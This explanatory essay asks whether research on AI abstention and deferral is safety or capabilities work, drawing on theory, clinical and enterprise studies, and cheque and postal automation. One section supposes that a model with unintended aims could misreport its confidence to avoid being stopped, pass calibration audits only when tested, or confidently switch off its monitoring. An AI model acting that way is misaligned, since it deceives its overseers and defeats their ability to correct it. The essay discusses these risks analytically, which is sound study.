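# Whether research on AI abstention and selective prediction counts as safety or capabilities work

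## What abstention research is, and the two labels in dispute

Abstention research studies how an AI system can decline to answer or act when it is likely to be wrong. For example, a program that screens medical scans might report a finding on the clear ones and leave the doubtful ones to a radiologist. The field goes back to Chow (1957), who treated a commercial problem, getting machines to read printed characters, as a statistical decision problem with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Later work used the names classification with a reject option, selective classification and learning with abstention. Selective prediction is the broadest term, and it covers systems that use a confidence score to decide which cases to answer.

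Whether abstention research counts as safety or capabilities work is unsettled. Safety research tries to reduce the harm that AI systems cause, and capabilities research tries to make the systems able to do more. A system that abstains well makes fewer mistakes on the cases it handles, so an organisation can give it work that it would not have trusted to a machine before. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) offers both benefits. Its method lets a user set a tolerable error rate for an already trained neural network, and the paper recommends the method for bringing such networks into mission-critical use. Someone who funds only safety work has to decide which of the two benefits the money would buy.

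### A predictor and a selection rule

A selective predictor has two parts. One is an ordinary predictor, f, which takes an input x and returns an answer. The other is a selection rule, g, which takes the same input and returns 1 if the system should give its answer and 0 if it should not. In practice g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, characterised such a pair by two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself:

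coverage = E[g(X)]

where E stands for the average over the cases that the system will meet. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases alone:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here Y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system answers. Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5 per cent. Selective risk excludes the 200 cases the system declined, which somebody else has to handle and may also get wrong.

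Neither number means much without the other. As El-Yaniv and Wiener remark, a rule that rejects every input makes no errors, while coverage of 100 per cent is just ordinary prediction. Between these extremes lies what they call the risk-coverage trade-off. A better confidence score improves the whole trade-off, and the system's owner can use the gain either to reduce errors or to answer more cases. In the example, the system might still answer 800 cases but make 24 mistakes, or it might answer 900 cases at the old error rate of 5 per cent. The first looks like a safety improvement and the second like a capability improvement, though the same technical advance can produce either.

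### Chow's rule

How likely to be right must an answer be before the system should give it? The standard result is Chow's rule, which takes its name from the author of *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and it follows from comparing two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention d. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Answering costs 1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore answer only when 1 − p ≤ d, which is to say when

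p ≥ 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If the best answers in three cases have a 95, 85 and 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected losses from answering are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. Under the rule, the system answers the first two and abstains on the third, for a total expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40. The total would be 0.60 if it answered all three or abstained on all three.

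When p is exactly 0.8, the two options have the same expected loss. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, follow most of the literature in keeping d below 0.5, which guarantees that the system never gives an answer that is more likely wrong than right. They also observe that the rule doesn't require the exact value of p, only whether it is above the threshold. At d = 0.2, the system answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

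Somebody has to set the cost d, which can be awkward when an error and an abstention do quite different kinds of harm. An engineer can avoid setting it by fixing the highest acceptable selective risk and maximising coverage, or by fixing the coverage and minimising selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same form of strategy, which answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and if necessary randomises among cases that fall exactly on it. So a hospital that sets a ceiling on errors and a call centre that sets a target for automation need the same kind of strategy, with different thresholds.

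### Calibration and discrimination

Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. A real system has only a confidence score, which can be good by one measure and useless by another. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and attaches 70 per cent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so a threshold can only accept all 100 or reject them all. At d = 0.2, Chow's rule would have the model abstain on everything. Suppose a second model also gets 70 right, but attaches 99 per cent confidence to each right answer and 95 per cent to each wrong one. It discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since the answers it marks as 95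 per cent certain are always wrong. A threshold of 80 per cent would accept all 30 mistakes. But an engineer who checks the scores against past cases can raise the threshold to 97 per cent, and the model will then answer only the 70 questions it gets right.

This repair does not work for the model that puts 70 per cent on everything. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, that rescaling the scores while keeping their order can fix calibration, but separating right answers from wrong ones that the original ranking has mixed up requires a better signal.

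The gap also appears in real systems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They counted a maths question as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on explanations from a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4 per cent of the maths questions and could in fact solve 81.8 per cent. These rates almost match, which is a coarse sort of calibration, but only 79.0 per cent of its individual choices were correct, slightly worse than if it had chosen to solve every question. Another version, which they trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct choice, chose correctly 87.8 per cent of the time.

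### Forms of abstention

A classifier abstains by returning a reject symbol in place of a label. A language model can say "I don't know", but it can also hedge or offer several conflicting conclusions. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats all of these responses as a spectrum. Open-ended text also doesn't come with a short list of labels and a probability for each, so developers have to get a confidence score some other way, for instance from the probabilities of the individual words or from the agreement among several answers to the same question.

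For a system that acts, abstaining means stopping. Rabanser gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down or halts in dense fog because its view of the road has become unreliable. A software agent might likewise pause before deleting a file. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car halts in a fast lane.

Deferral is abstention in which the case goes to a person or another system, as with the delegated questions that Yang and colleagues studied. In the branch of the field called learning to defer, developers train the selection rule to account for the recipient's strengths. The system may then hand over a case that it would probably get right, if the recipient is even more likely to get it right, and keep a hard case on which the recipient would do worse.

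Wen and colleagues give three grounds on which a language model should abstain: the query may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. The third ground covers refusals of harmful requests, which fall outside the argument over safety and capabilities. That argument concerns withholding answers and actions that are likely to be wrong. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to produce correct instructions. The instructions are dangerous because of what the user could do with them, and an estimate of the chance of error doesn't measure that danger.

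### What "capabilities" can mean

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use "general capabilities" to mean such things as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. Work aimed at safety can raise these as a side effect, which they call a capabilities externality. Truthfulness is one of their examples. A developer can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, better calibrated or more honest. Because greater accuracy advances general capabilities, they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. They also ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety metric and a proxy for general capabilities, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet.

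Their worked example is anomaly detection, the flagging of unfamiliar inputs, where they found that progress is possible without a substantial externality. Applying their test to abstention is a small extension, since abstention also depends on a score that indicates likely error.

The wish to avoid externalities rests on a policy of differential development, which means advancing protective technologies faster than risky ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans on technologies with large commercial potential are hard to enforce, but that people can still influence the rate and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. They should try, for example, to have vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread. He considered developments that advance offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a country that can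 be trusted with them makes them first. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues recommended the approach to research funders and regulators, and named AI among the fields where it looks promising. They would advance defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. They add that somebody must be able to foresee, or at least identify, what a technology will do to the risk, a condition that is important for abstention.

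That is difficult because "capabilities" has several meanings. It can mean a stronger model, one that gets more questions right even when it has to answer all of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika's proxies measure this. It can also mean a more useful product, where the model is no better at the task but people can rely on it for work they would not have given it before. Or it can mean faster investment in AI, where revenue from the more useful product pays for larger models and more research, which make some later system stronger.

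A project can have one of these three effects without the others. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method adds a reject option to a trained network without changing the network itself, so the model is no stronger. The product may still be far more useful, though an accuracy benchmark that forces an answer to every question would show no change. Whether investment speeds up depends on who sells the product and what they do with the proceeds. Yang and colleagues retrained the same model that solves the questions, so whether it became stronger has to be measured. Two people could agree on every fact about either kind of project and still disagree about whether it is capabilities work, because one is considering the model's strength and the other is considering the project's effect on the market.

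Very little published work addresses how to classify abstention research. Most of the relevant arguments come from debates about calibration, reliability and training on human feedback, and have to be extended to cover abstention. They support three views. On the pure-safety view, abstention research reduces the harm AI systems do without making them more capable. On the dual-use view, the same advance prevents errors and allows more automation, so its net effect depends on how people use it. On the third view, abstention research is capabilities work, and labeling it safety is an example of safetywashing, critics' term for presenting a general capability gain as progress in safety.

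## How deferral lowers the harm done per decision

The pure-safety view rests on what happens in a single doubtful case. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. For one patient, the model's best answer is "no pneumonia", with a confidence score of 0.62. The hospital's threshold is 0.90, so the selection rule withholds the answer and sends the X-ray to a radiologist. Without the rule, the hospital would have acted on an answer that had a 38 per cent chance of being wrong, assuming the score is well calibrated. If the radiologist misreads X-rays like this one 10 per cent of the time, deferral cuts the chance of an error from 38 to 10 per cent.

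Deferral can fail at every step. The model may give a wrong answer a high score, the threshold may suit last year's patients better than this year's, and knowing that the model abstained may change how the radiologist reads the image. Chow's rule represents everything after the threshold as one number, the penalty for abstaining. When a person takes over the case, much of that penalty comes from the person's own mistakes, which are more common on some cases than on others.

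### Adding up the errors of machines and people

Let c be the coverage, r the selective risk, and h the error rate of the people who receive the deferred cases. Then

total error rate = c · r + (1 − c) · h

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases alone and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. Now suppose it instead defers the 3,000 cases on which it is least confident to people. If it gets 3 per cent of the other 7,000 wrong, it makes 210 errors. If people get 5 per cent of the deferred cases wrong, they add 150, for a total of 360. People deciding all 10,000 cases at the same 5 per cent error rate would make 500 errors.

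The deferred cases are probably harder for people too, since a blurred X-ray is difficult for anyone to read. If people err on 10 per cent of them, they add 300 errors, for a total of 510. That is still far fewer than the model would make alone, but slightly more than the 500 errors people would make working alone.

The ten extra errors come from the 7,000 cases the model decides, since people decide the 3,000 hard cases whether or not the organisation uses the model. If people make 500 errors overall and 300 of them fall on the hard cases, they would make 200 on the other 7,000, where the model makes 210. In the more favourable version, where people err on 5 per cent of cases, hard or easy, they would make 350 errors on those 7,000, so the model's 210 is an improvement.

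Whether deferral improves on the model working alone depends on the deferred cases. The model must have made 790 of its original 1,000 errors on those cases, an error rate of 26 per cent, so people do much better with an error rate of either 5 or 10 per cent. Adding deferral will therefore usually reduce errors in an organisation that has already automated everything, but an organisation that is replacing people will reduce errors only if the model makes fewer errors than those people on the cases it keeps.

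To calculate harm per decision from errors, an analyst has to weight each kind of error by the damage it does and add the harm from any delay. For example, a missed pneumonia is usually worse than an unneeded course of antibiotics. The calculation also assumes a fixed 10,000 cases, though a system that is safer per decision may be used more.

### What clinicians do when the AI abstains

An analyst could estimate h by having people decide the deferred cases without AI. Researchers who simulate teams of people and machines often do this, collecting decisions from each separately and combining them afterwards. This method assumes that people who are told the AI has abstained decide as they would with no AI involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine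 US states.

The clinicians, mostly physicians, diagnosed and treated patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. Jabbour and colleagues prepared 45 cases from real hospital records and gave each clinician nine. The first three came without AI input. For the other six, clinicians were randomly assigned to see either all of a model's predictions or a version that withheld some and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in the second group first had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that a deferral was not evidence for or against a disease.

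No confidence score decided which predictions to withhold. The researchers used the known diagnoses to pick out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, a set on which it was right only 10 per cent of the time. A weak selection rule therefore can't explain the results. For those 28 predictions, the revised analysis gives these rates:

| | Clinicians alone | Shown the AI's mostly wrong predictions | Told that the AI deferred |
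|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 28% | 44% | 21% |

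Hiding the bad predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments they had caused, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians who knew the AI had abstained failed to treat 42 per cent of the patients who needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent when they worked without AI, a statistically significant difference. They also missed more diagnoses (46 per cent compared with 39), though Jabbour and colleagues do not mark that increase as significant. Overall treatment accuracy fell from 62 to 55 per cent, but this change was not significant either.

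Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have done less after a deferral because they took it as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the earlier question. The conditions for which the screen did show a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Experience may matter, since missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The experiment was an online survey, so it is unclear how large the effect would be on a ward or after proper training.

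The study also supports the worry about hard cases. Unaided clinicians made the right treatment decision in 76 per cent of cases where the model was mostly right, but in only 62 per cent of cases where it was mostly wrong. A hospital that estimated h from its doctors' average performance would set it too low.

Abstention probably still reduced the number of mistakes overall in this experiment. On the predictions that everyone saw, treatment accuracy rose from 76 per cent to 83 per cent in the group whose AI sometimes deferred. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a treatment accuracy of about 73 per cent for clinicians alone, 75 per cent with every prediction shown and 77 per cent with abstention. Whether abstention reduces harm depends on how much worse it is to miss a treatment than to give one needlessly, and on whether real selection rules can come close to the one in the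 experiment, which the researchers built from the right answers.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

In the 10,000-case example, 210 errors remain among the cases the model does not defer. No person reviews these errors because the model's confidence was above the threshold. A higher threshold would send some of them to a person, but not those on which the model is as confident as it is on its best answers.

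Better scores would help, but only to a limited extent. Rabanser compares a real selective classifier with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and divides the gap between them into five parts. One is noise, where the input doesn't determine the answer. The others are the limits of the model, mistakes in the ranking, the small samples from which engineers estimate performance, and a remainder that includes changes in the data after training.

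Such changes are particularly dangerous because the organisation chooses its threshold on past cases. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data, but the model still gives them high scores. If its error rate on the cases it keeps rises from 3 to 8 per cent, it makes 560 errors on 7,000 cases. People with a 5 per cent error rate make another 150 on the remaining 3,000, bringing the total to 710, compared with the 500 they would have made alone. The model would still defer 3,000 cases, so a manager who watched only the deferral rate would not notice the increase in errors.

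### Who bears the remaining errors

The average error rate can fall while the error rate for some people rises. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients who have no tube or other device, and these patients may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

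Abstention raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the model had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities and could use gender as a clue, accuracy in the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose in every group, but not equally. When the model went from answering everything to answering half, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst-off group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

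A confidence threshold removes the least confident answers first. In a group where the model is usually right, those answers contain more than their share of mistakes, so removing them improves accuracy. In a group where the model is usually wrong, they can contain more than their share of correct answers. Suppose the model classifies 40 of 100 people in such a group correctly. If it abstains on the 40 least confident cases and 20 of those were correct, 20 of the remaining 60 are correct, and accuracy falls from 40 to 33 per cent. Jones and colleagues proved that when confidence is spread symmetrically, and under a fairly mild condition on the shape of that spread, more abstention always improves accuracy if it was above 50 per cent before any abstention, and always reduces it if it was below.

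Researchers have found a partial remedy for abstention that improves accuracy for some groups but not others. If developers train the model to minimise its error on the worst-off group, the groups start from similar accuracies and abstention then improves accuracy for all of them. This requires group labels during training, which developers don't always have. These results cover only the cases the model answers. A group with many deferred cases may get better decisions from people, or it may just wait longer.

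An institution may also want some people to wait. A lender, for example, could train its model to report low confidence for applicants from a particular district, even though it predicts their repayments well, and send them all to a review that takes months. Rabanser showed that a company can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate overall, so the usual tests don't detect the manipulation. The company can then pass off a refusal of service as caution.

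Rabanser proposes a calibration audit as a defence. If a model is right about 95 per cent of the people in some group but reports 60 per cent confidence in each answer, somebody has probably lowered the confidence on purpose. The audit includes a cryptographic proof that the reported confidence came from the model, which the company can supply without revealing the model. An auditor would still need test cases from the affected group. Without such an audit, a regulator who counted abstention as a safety feature could give a company credit for discriminating.

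### Asking for help before irreversible actions

Counting 360 errors as better than 1,000 assumes that errors can be added up, but that assumption fails when a single error is irreparable. The argument that abstention matters for catastrophic risk comes mainly from a small body of theory about agents that learn while they act. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees in effect try everything and see what happens, so an agent using one finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. If the agent can ask a person first, it can get the same information without taking the action.

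Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. At each step t of their model, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

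μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks at each step reduce the product of the per-step chances of avoiding catastrophe much more than they reduce the average. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore measure regret, the gap between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows. They also want the agent to ask for help on a shrinking share of steps, since an agent that always needs supervision saves little work.

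Their first theorem is negative. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. To prove this, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most of the sections it meets, and it guesses wrong a constant fraction of the time. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

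The positive theorem further assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that this class is simple enough to learn by standard methods in a world without catastrophes. Both theorems assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows a standard learning method but asks for help when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended for any similar input. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes. Asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how bad each mistake can be, because a mistake in a familiar situation is only slightly riskier than the mentor's choice. Together they bring both the regret and the rate of asking down to zero. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be careless too.

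This theorem only requires an agent to avoid disaster, so a useless agent could satisfy it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward when some actions cannot be undone. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run and, as before, its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

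They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. One reason is the number of questions, which grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving aside constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten, which is more than one for every two steps. Real situations have far more than ten dimensions, though an initial set of recorded examples might reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from old ones, which in effect requires a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody knows how to build such a detector, and the new scanner in the hospital example shows what happens without one.

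*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier method that needs no measure of distance. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it observes more. It takes the most probable models until together they cover, say, 95 per cent of the probability, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. An untried action will often turn out badly in at least one of these models, so the agent tends to avoid it. Left alone, the agent would hardly explore, so it hands the decision to a mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do better than its own pessimistic plan by more than a random margin.

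Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of handing over a decision falls to zero. They also proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as the designers like, it will never cause an event that has not happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event in advance, which matters because nobody can list every possible disaster. But the mentor may still cause such an event, and the guarantee no longer covers that event once it has happened. The proof assumes that the agent's list of models includes the true world and that the policies it considers include the mentor's. A list long enough to make this plausible is too long for any real computer to work through, so the agent is theoretical.

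The theory therefore shows that asking for help can, in principle, replace dangerous trial and error. This is a stronger claim than the error count supports, because it concerns harms that no later success could make up for. The theory also assumes that agents always follow the asking rule, whereas the best of the robot-planning models that Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* abstained on only 39.0 per cent of the instructions that called for it.

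### A system with its own aims

In both lines of theory, the designers write the rule for when to ask, and the agent cannot bypass it. In a large trained model, however, the confidence signal comes from the same training as the rest of the model's behaviour. If that training has left the model with aims its developers did not intend, asking for help may interfere with those aims, because the person it asks could stop the action. A capable system might therefore report high confidence and go ahead without asking.

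Rabanser's analysis of the five sources of error likewise assumes that a model's signals may be inaccurate but are not deliberately misleading. Rabanser goes on to study dishonesty by the company operating the model, and the proposed audit might not detect dishonesty by the model itself. The audit compares confidence with accuracy on test cases whose answers the auditor knows, so a model that could tell tests from real use could be well calibrated in tests and misleading in real use.

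Deferral can also fail when a system reports its confidence honestly. A confidence score estimates how likely an answer or action is to be a mistake by some standard. If that standard is the system's own aim, the system may be rightly confident in a plan to switch off its monitoring. Abstention guards against catastrophes caused by error, but a system that causes harm competently and on purpose could have an accurate score and a well-chosen threshold and still never refer the case to a person.

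## How deferral lets more work be automated

Deferral can also change how much work an organisation automates. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and will let a model settle claims unattended only if it gets no more than 3 per cent of them wrong. When the model has to decide every claim, it gets 10 per cent wrong, so the insurer automates nothing. Then its engineers add a confidence score. The 7,000 claims on which the model is most confident contain 210 errors, or 3 per cent, so the insurer can leave those to the model and keep its staff on the other 3,000. The automated share rises from zero to 70 per cent without any improvement in the model itself.

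The dual-use view depends on this mechanism, which works only if the error limit is what keeps the organisation from automating more. An insurer willing to accept a 10 per cent error rate would have automated everything anyway, and deferral would only reduce its mistakes. If the law required a person to decide every claim, deferral would not allow any claims to be automated. So an automated system that defers some cases doesn't prove that deferral led to the automation. One also has to know what the organisation would have done with the same model if it could not abstain.

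### What each case costs

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study of when companies can rely on AI agents, give a simple formula for the average cost of a case:

cost per case = kₘ + (1 − c) · kₕ

Here kₘ is the cost of running the machine, kₕ is the cost of having a person handle a deferred case, and c is coverage, so 1 − c is the deferred share. Every case incurs kₘ because the machine has to work on it before anyone knows whether to defer it.

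If the insurer pays $0.50 to run the model on a claim and $10 for a person to settle one, a claim costs $10 when people settle them all. When the model defers 30% of claims to people, a claim costs 0.50 + 0.30 × 10 = $3.50 on average. If each member of staff settles 200 claims a month, the insurer needs 15 people instead of 50.

Suppose the engineers improve the score's discrimination without changing the model's answers. With the old score, 790 of the model's 1,000 errors were among its 3,000 least confident claims. With the new one, 760 are among the 2,000 least confident. The other 8,000 claims contain 240 errors, which is still 3 per cent, so the insurer can meet the same error limit by deferring 2,000 claims instead of 3,000. This cuts the cost per claim to $2.50 and the staff by a third, to ten.

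Deferral is cheaper than using people alone whenever kₘ is less than c · kₕ. At the insurer's prices, this requires coverage of only 5 per cent. The organisation also has to buy equipment, connect it to its other systems and train staff, so it needs higher coverage to recover those fixed costs.

The deferred cases may also take people longer. If each of the 3,000 hard claims costs $20 to settle, the average cost per claim is $6.50, and the insurer saves 35 per cent instead of 65. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that review effort varies and recommend using the actual cost of each case where an organisation knows it.

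### Sixteen systems on clinical audits

The most detailed measurements of this trade-off come from READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), an evaluation method that Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI propose. Scale AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, so it would gain if companies decided they needed such a test before deploying an agent.

The task is to audit patient records after the fact, for example to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The AI system searches the record, applies the relevant clinical standard and gives one of four verdicts, with a percentage confidence: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. An indeterminate verdict can be the right answer, so it doesn't count as a deferral. A case goes to a human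 reviewer only if the system's confidence is below a threshold.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using half of the cases to choose a deferral threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They wanted each system and its reviewers together to get 76 per cent of verdicts right. Because a threshold that barely meets the target on one set of cases often misses it on the next, they looked for thresholds that reached 81 per cent on the first half. A system qualified if the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on combined accuracy in the second half was at least 76 per cent. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of the deferred cases right, but nobody reviewed those cases.

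On the first half of the cases, none of the 16 systems reached 76 per cent without deferral, though three reached 75.7. With deferral, 14 reached 76 per cent while still deciding some cases without review, one reached it only by deferring every case, and one fell short. Among the 14, the share of cases that needed review ranged from 21.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 67.7 per cent for Kimi-K2.7-Code.

Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review:

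| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when deciding every case | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Correct verdicts, system and reviewers together | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For every 10,000 audits, a hospital would need people to review 3,920 with GPT-5.4 and 2,960 with Sonnet 5. At $30 per review, the reviews would cost $28,800 less with Sonnet 5, even though GPT-5.4 was very slightly more accurate. Across all 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated.

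Part of the benefit would exist without any confidence score. The researchers assume that reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, so sending them cases at random would also raise average accuracy. To reach 81 per cent that way, a hospital would have to send them about 48 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and 49 per cent of Sonnet 5's. The confidence scores therefore reduced the share of cases needing review by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5. The reduction is fairly small for GPT-5.4, whose scores are only a little better than chance.

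Systems with better discrimination sometimes needed more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen had the better discrimination score, but it needed review on 61.9 per cent of cases, compared with 33.9 per cent for MiniMax. Many systems use only a few confidence values, such as 90 or 95 per cent, which limits where the threshold can be set. For Qwen, the nearest usable threshold gave 87.4 per cent correct verdicts, far more than the target, and this extra reliability required extra review. Comparisons at a single target are therefore noisy, including the one between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 both needed less review and ended up more reliable.

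The assumption about reviewers matters more. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians got only 62 per cent of diagnoses right after a deferral, though the task was different and the cases were hard. If reviewers were right only that often, neither GPT-5.4 nor Sonnet 5 would qualify.

The assumption also limits what deferral can achieve. At a target of 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to review. The five-point margin raises that target to 90 per cent, which only the reviewers could reach. Even at the lower target, about 16 per cent of the verdicts Sonnet 5 issued without review were wrong (calculated from the reported figures). A hospital might accept that error rate for a first pass through old records, but probably not for treatment decisions.

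READY shows that deferral can bring a system within a limit it would otherwise exceed. It cannot show that anyone adopted a system for this reason, because no hospital was deciding whether to use one. Evidence of adoption for this reason has to come from organisations that did automate.

### Cheques and envelopes

Banks and post offices later had to get machines to read characters, the problem Chow had studied in 1957. They handled millions of documents a day, many of them handwritten, and employed clerks who could type in whatever a machine failed to read.

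By the 1990s, banks' standard for an economically viable automatic cheque reader was that it read 50 per cent of cheques correctly, rejected 49 per cent and misread 1 per cent. Its error rate on the cheques it accepted was therefore about 2 per cent. A machine could leave about half the cheques to people and still be worth buying, provided it misread very few of the rest.

One of the first systems to meet this standard went into several US banks in June 1996 and was soon reading millions of cheques a day. In a test on 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82 per cent correctly, rejected 17 per cent and misread 1 per cent. The previous system had read 68 per cent correctly, rejected 31 per cent and also misread 1 per cent. The new system therefore cut the clerks' share of the work by almost half without raising the error rate.

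This is the strongest case for saying that deferral caused adoption, because the banks' buying standard included the rejected cheques. If the new system had been forced to read all 646, it would have needed to get nearly all of the doubtful 17 per cent right to keep its errors to 1 per cent. But better abstention was not the main reason the clerks' share fell; the engineers credited a larger neural network with more training data, better use of the rules for how people write amounts, and a design that was easier to adjust. A more accurate reader has fewer doubtful cases to defer. Either a better model or a better confidence score can raise coverage, and the formula for cost per case does not show which one did.

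The US Postal Service did the same with envelopes. When its machines could not read an address, they sent an image to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer typed in what was needed. According to WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually*, the sorting plant then applied the right barcode to the envelope, which continued through the automated line, so nobody had to sort it by hand.

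At first this took many people. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), the first centre opened in 1994, there were 55 within three years, and the keyers processed 19 billion images in 1997. The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' union magazine, reported that the centres once employed about 32,000 keyers. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) reports that in the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they received.

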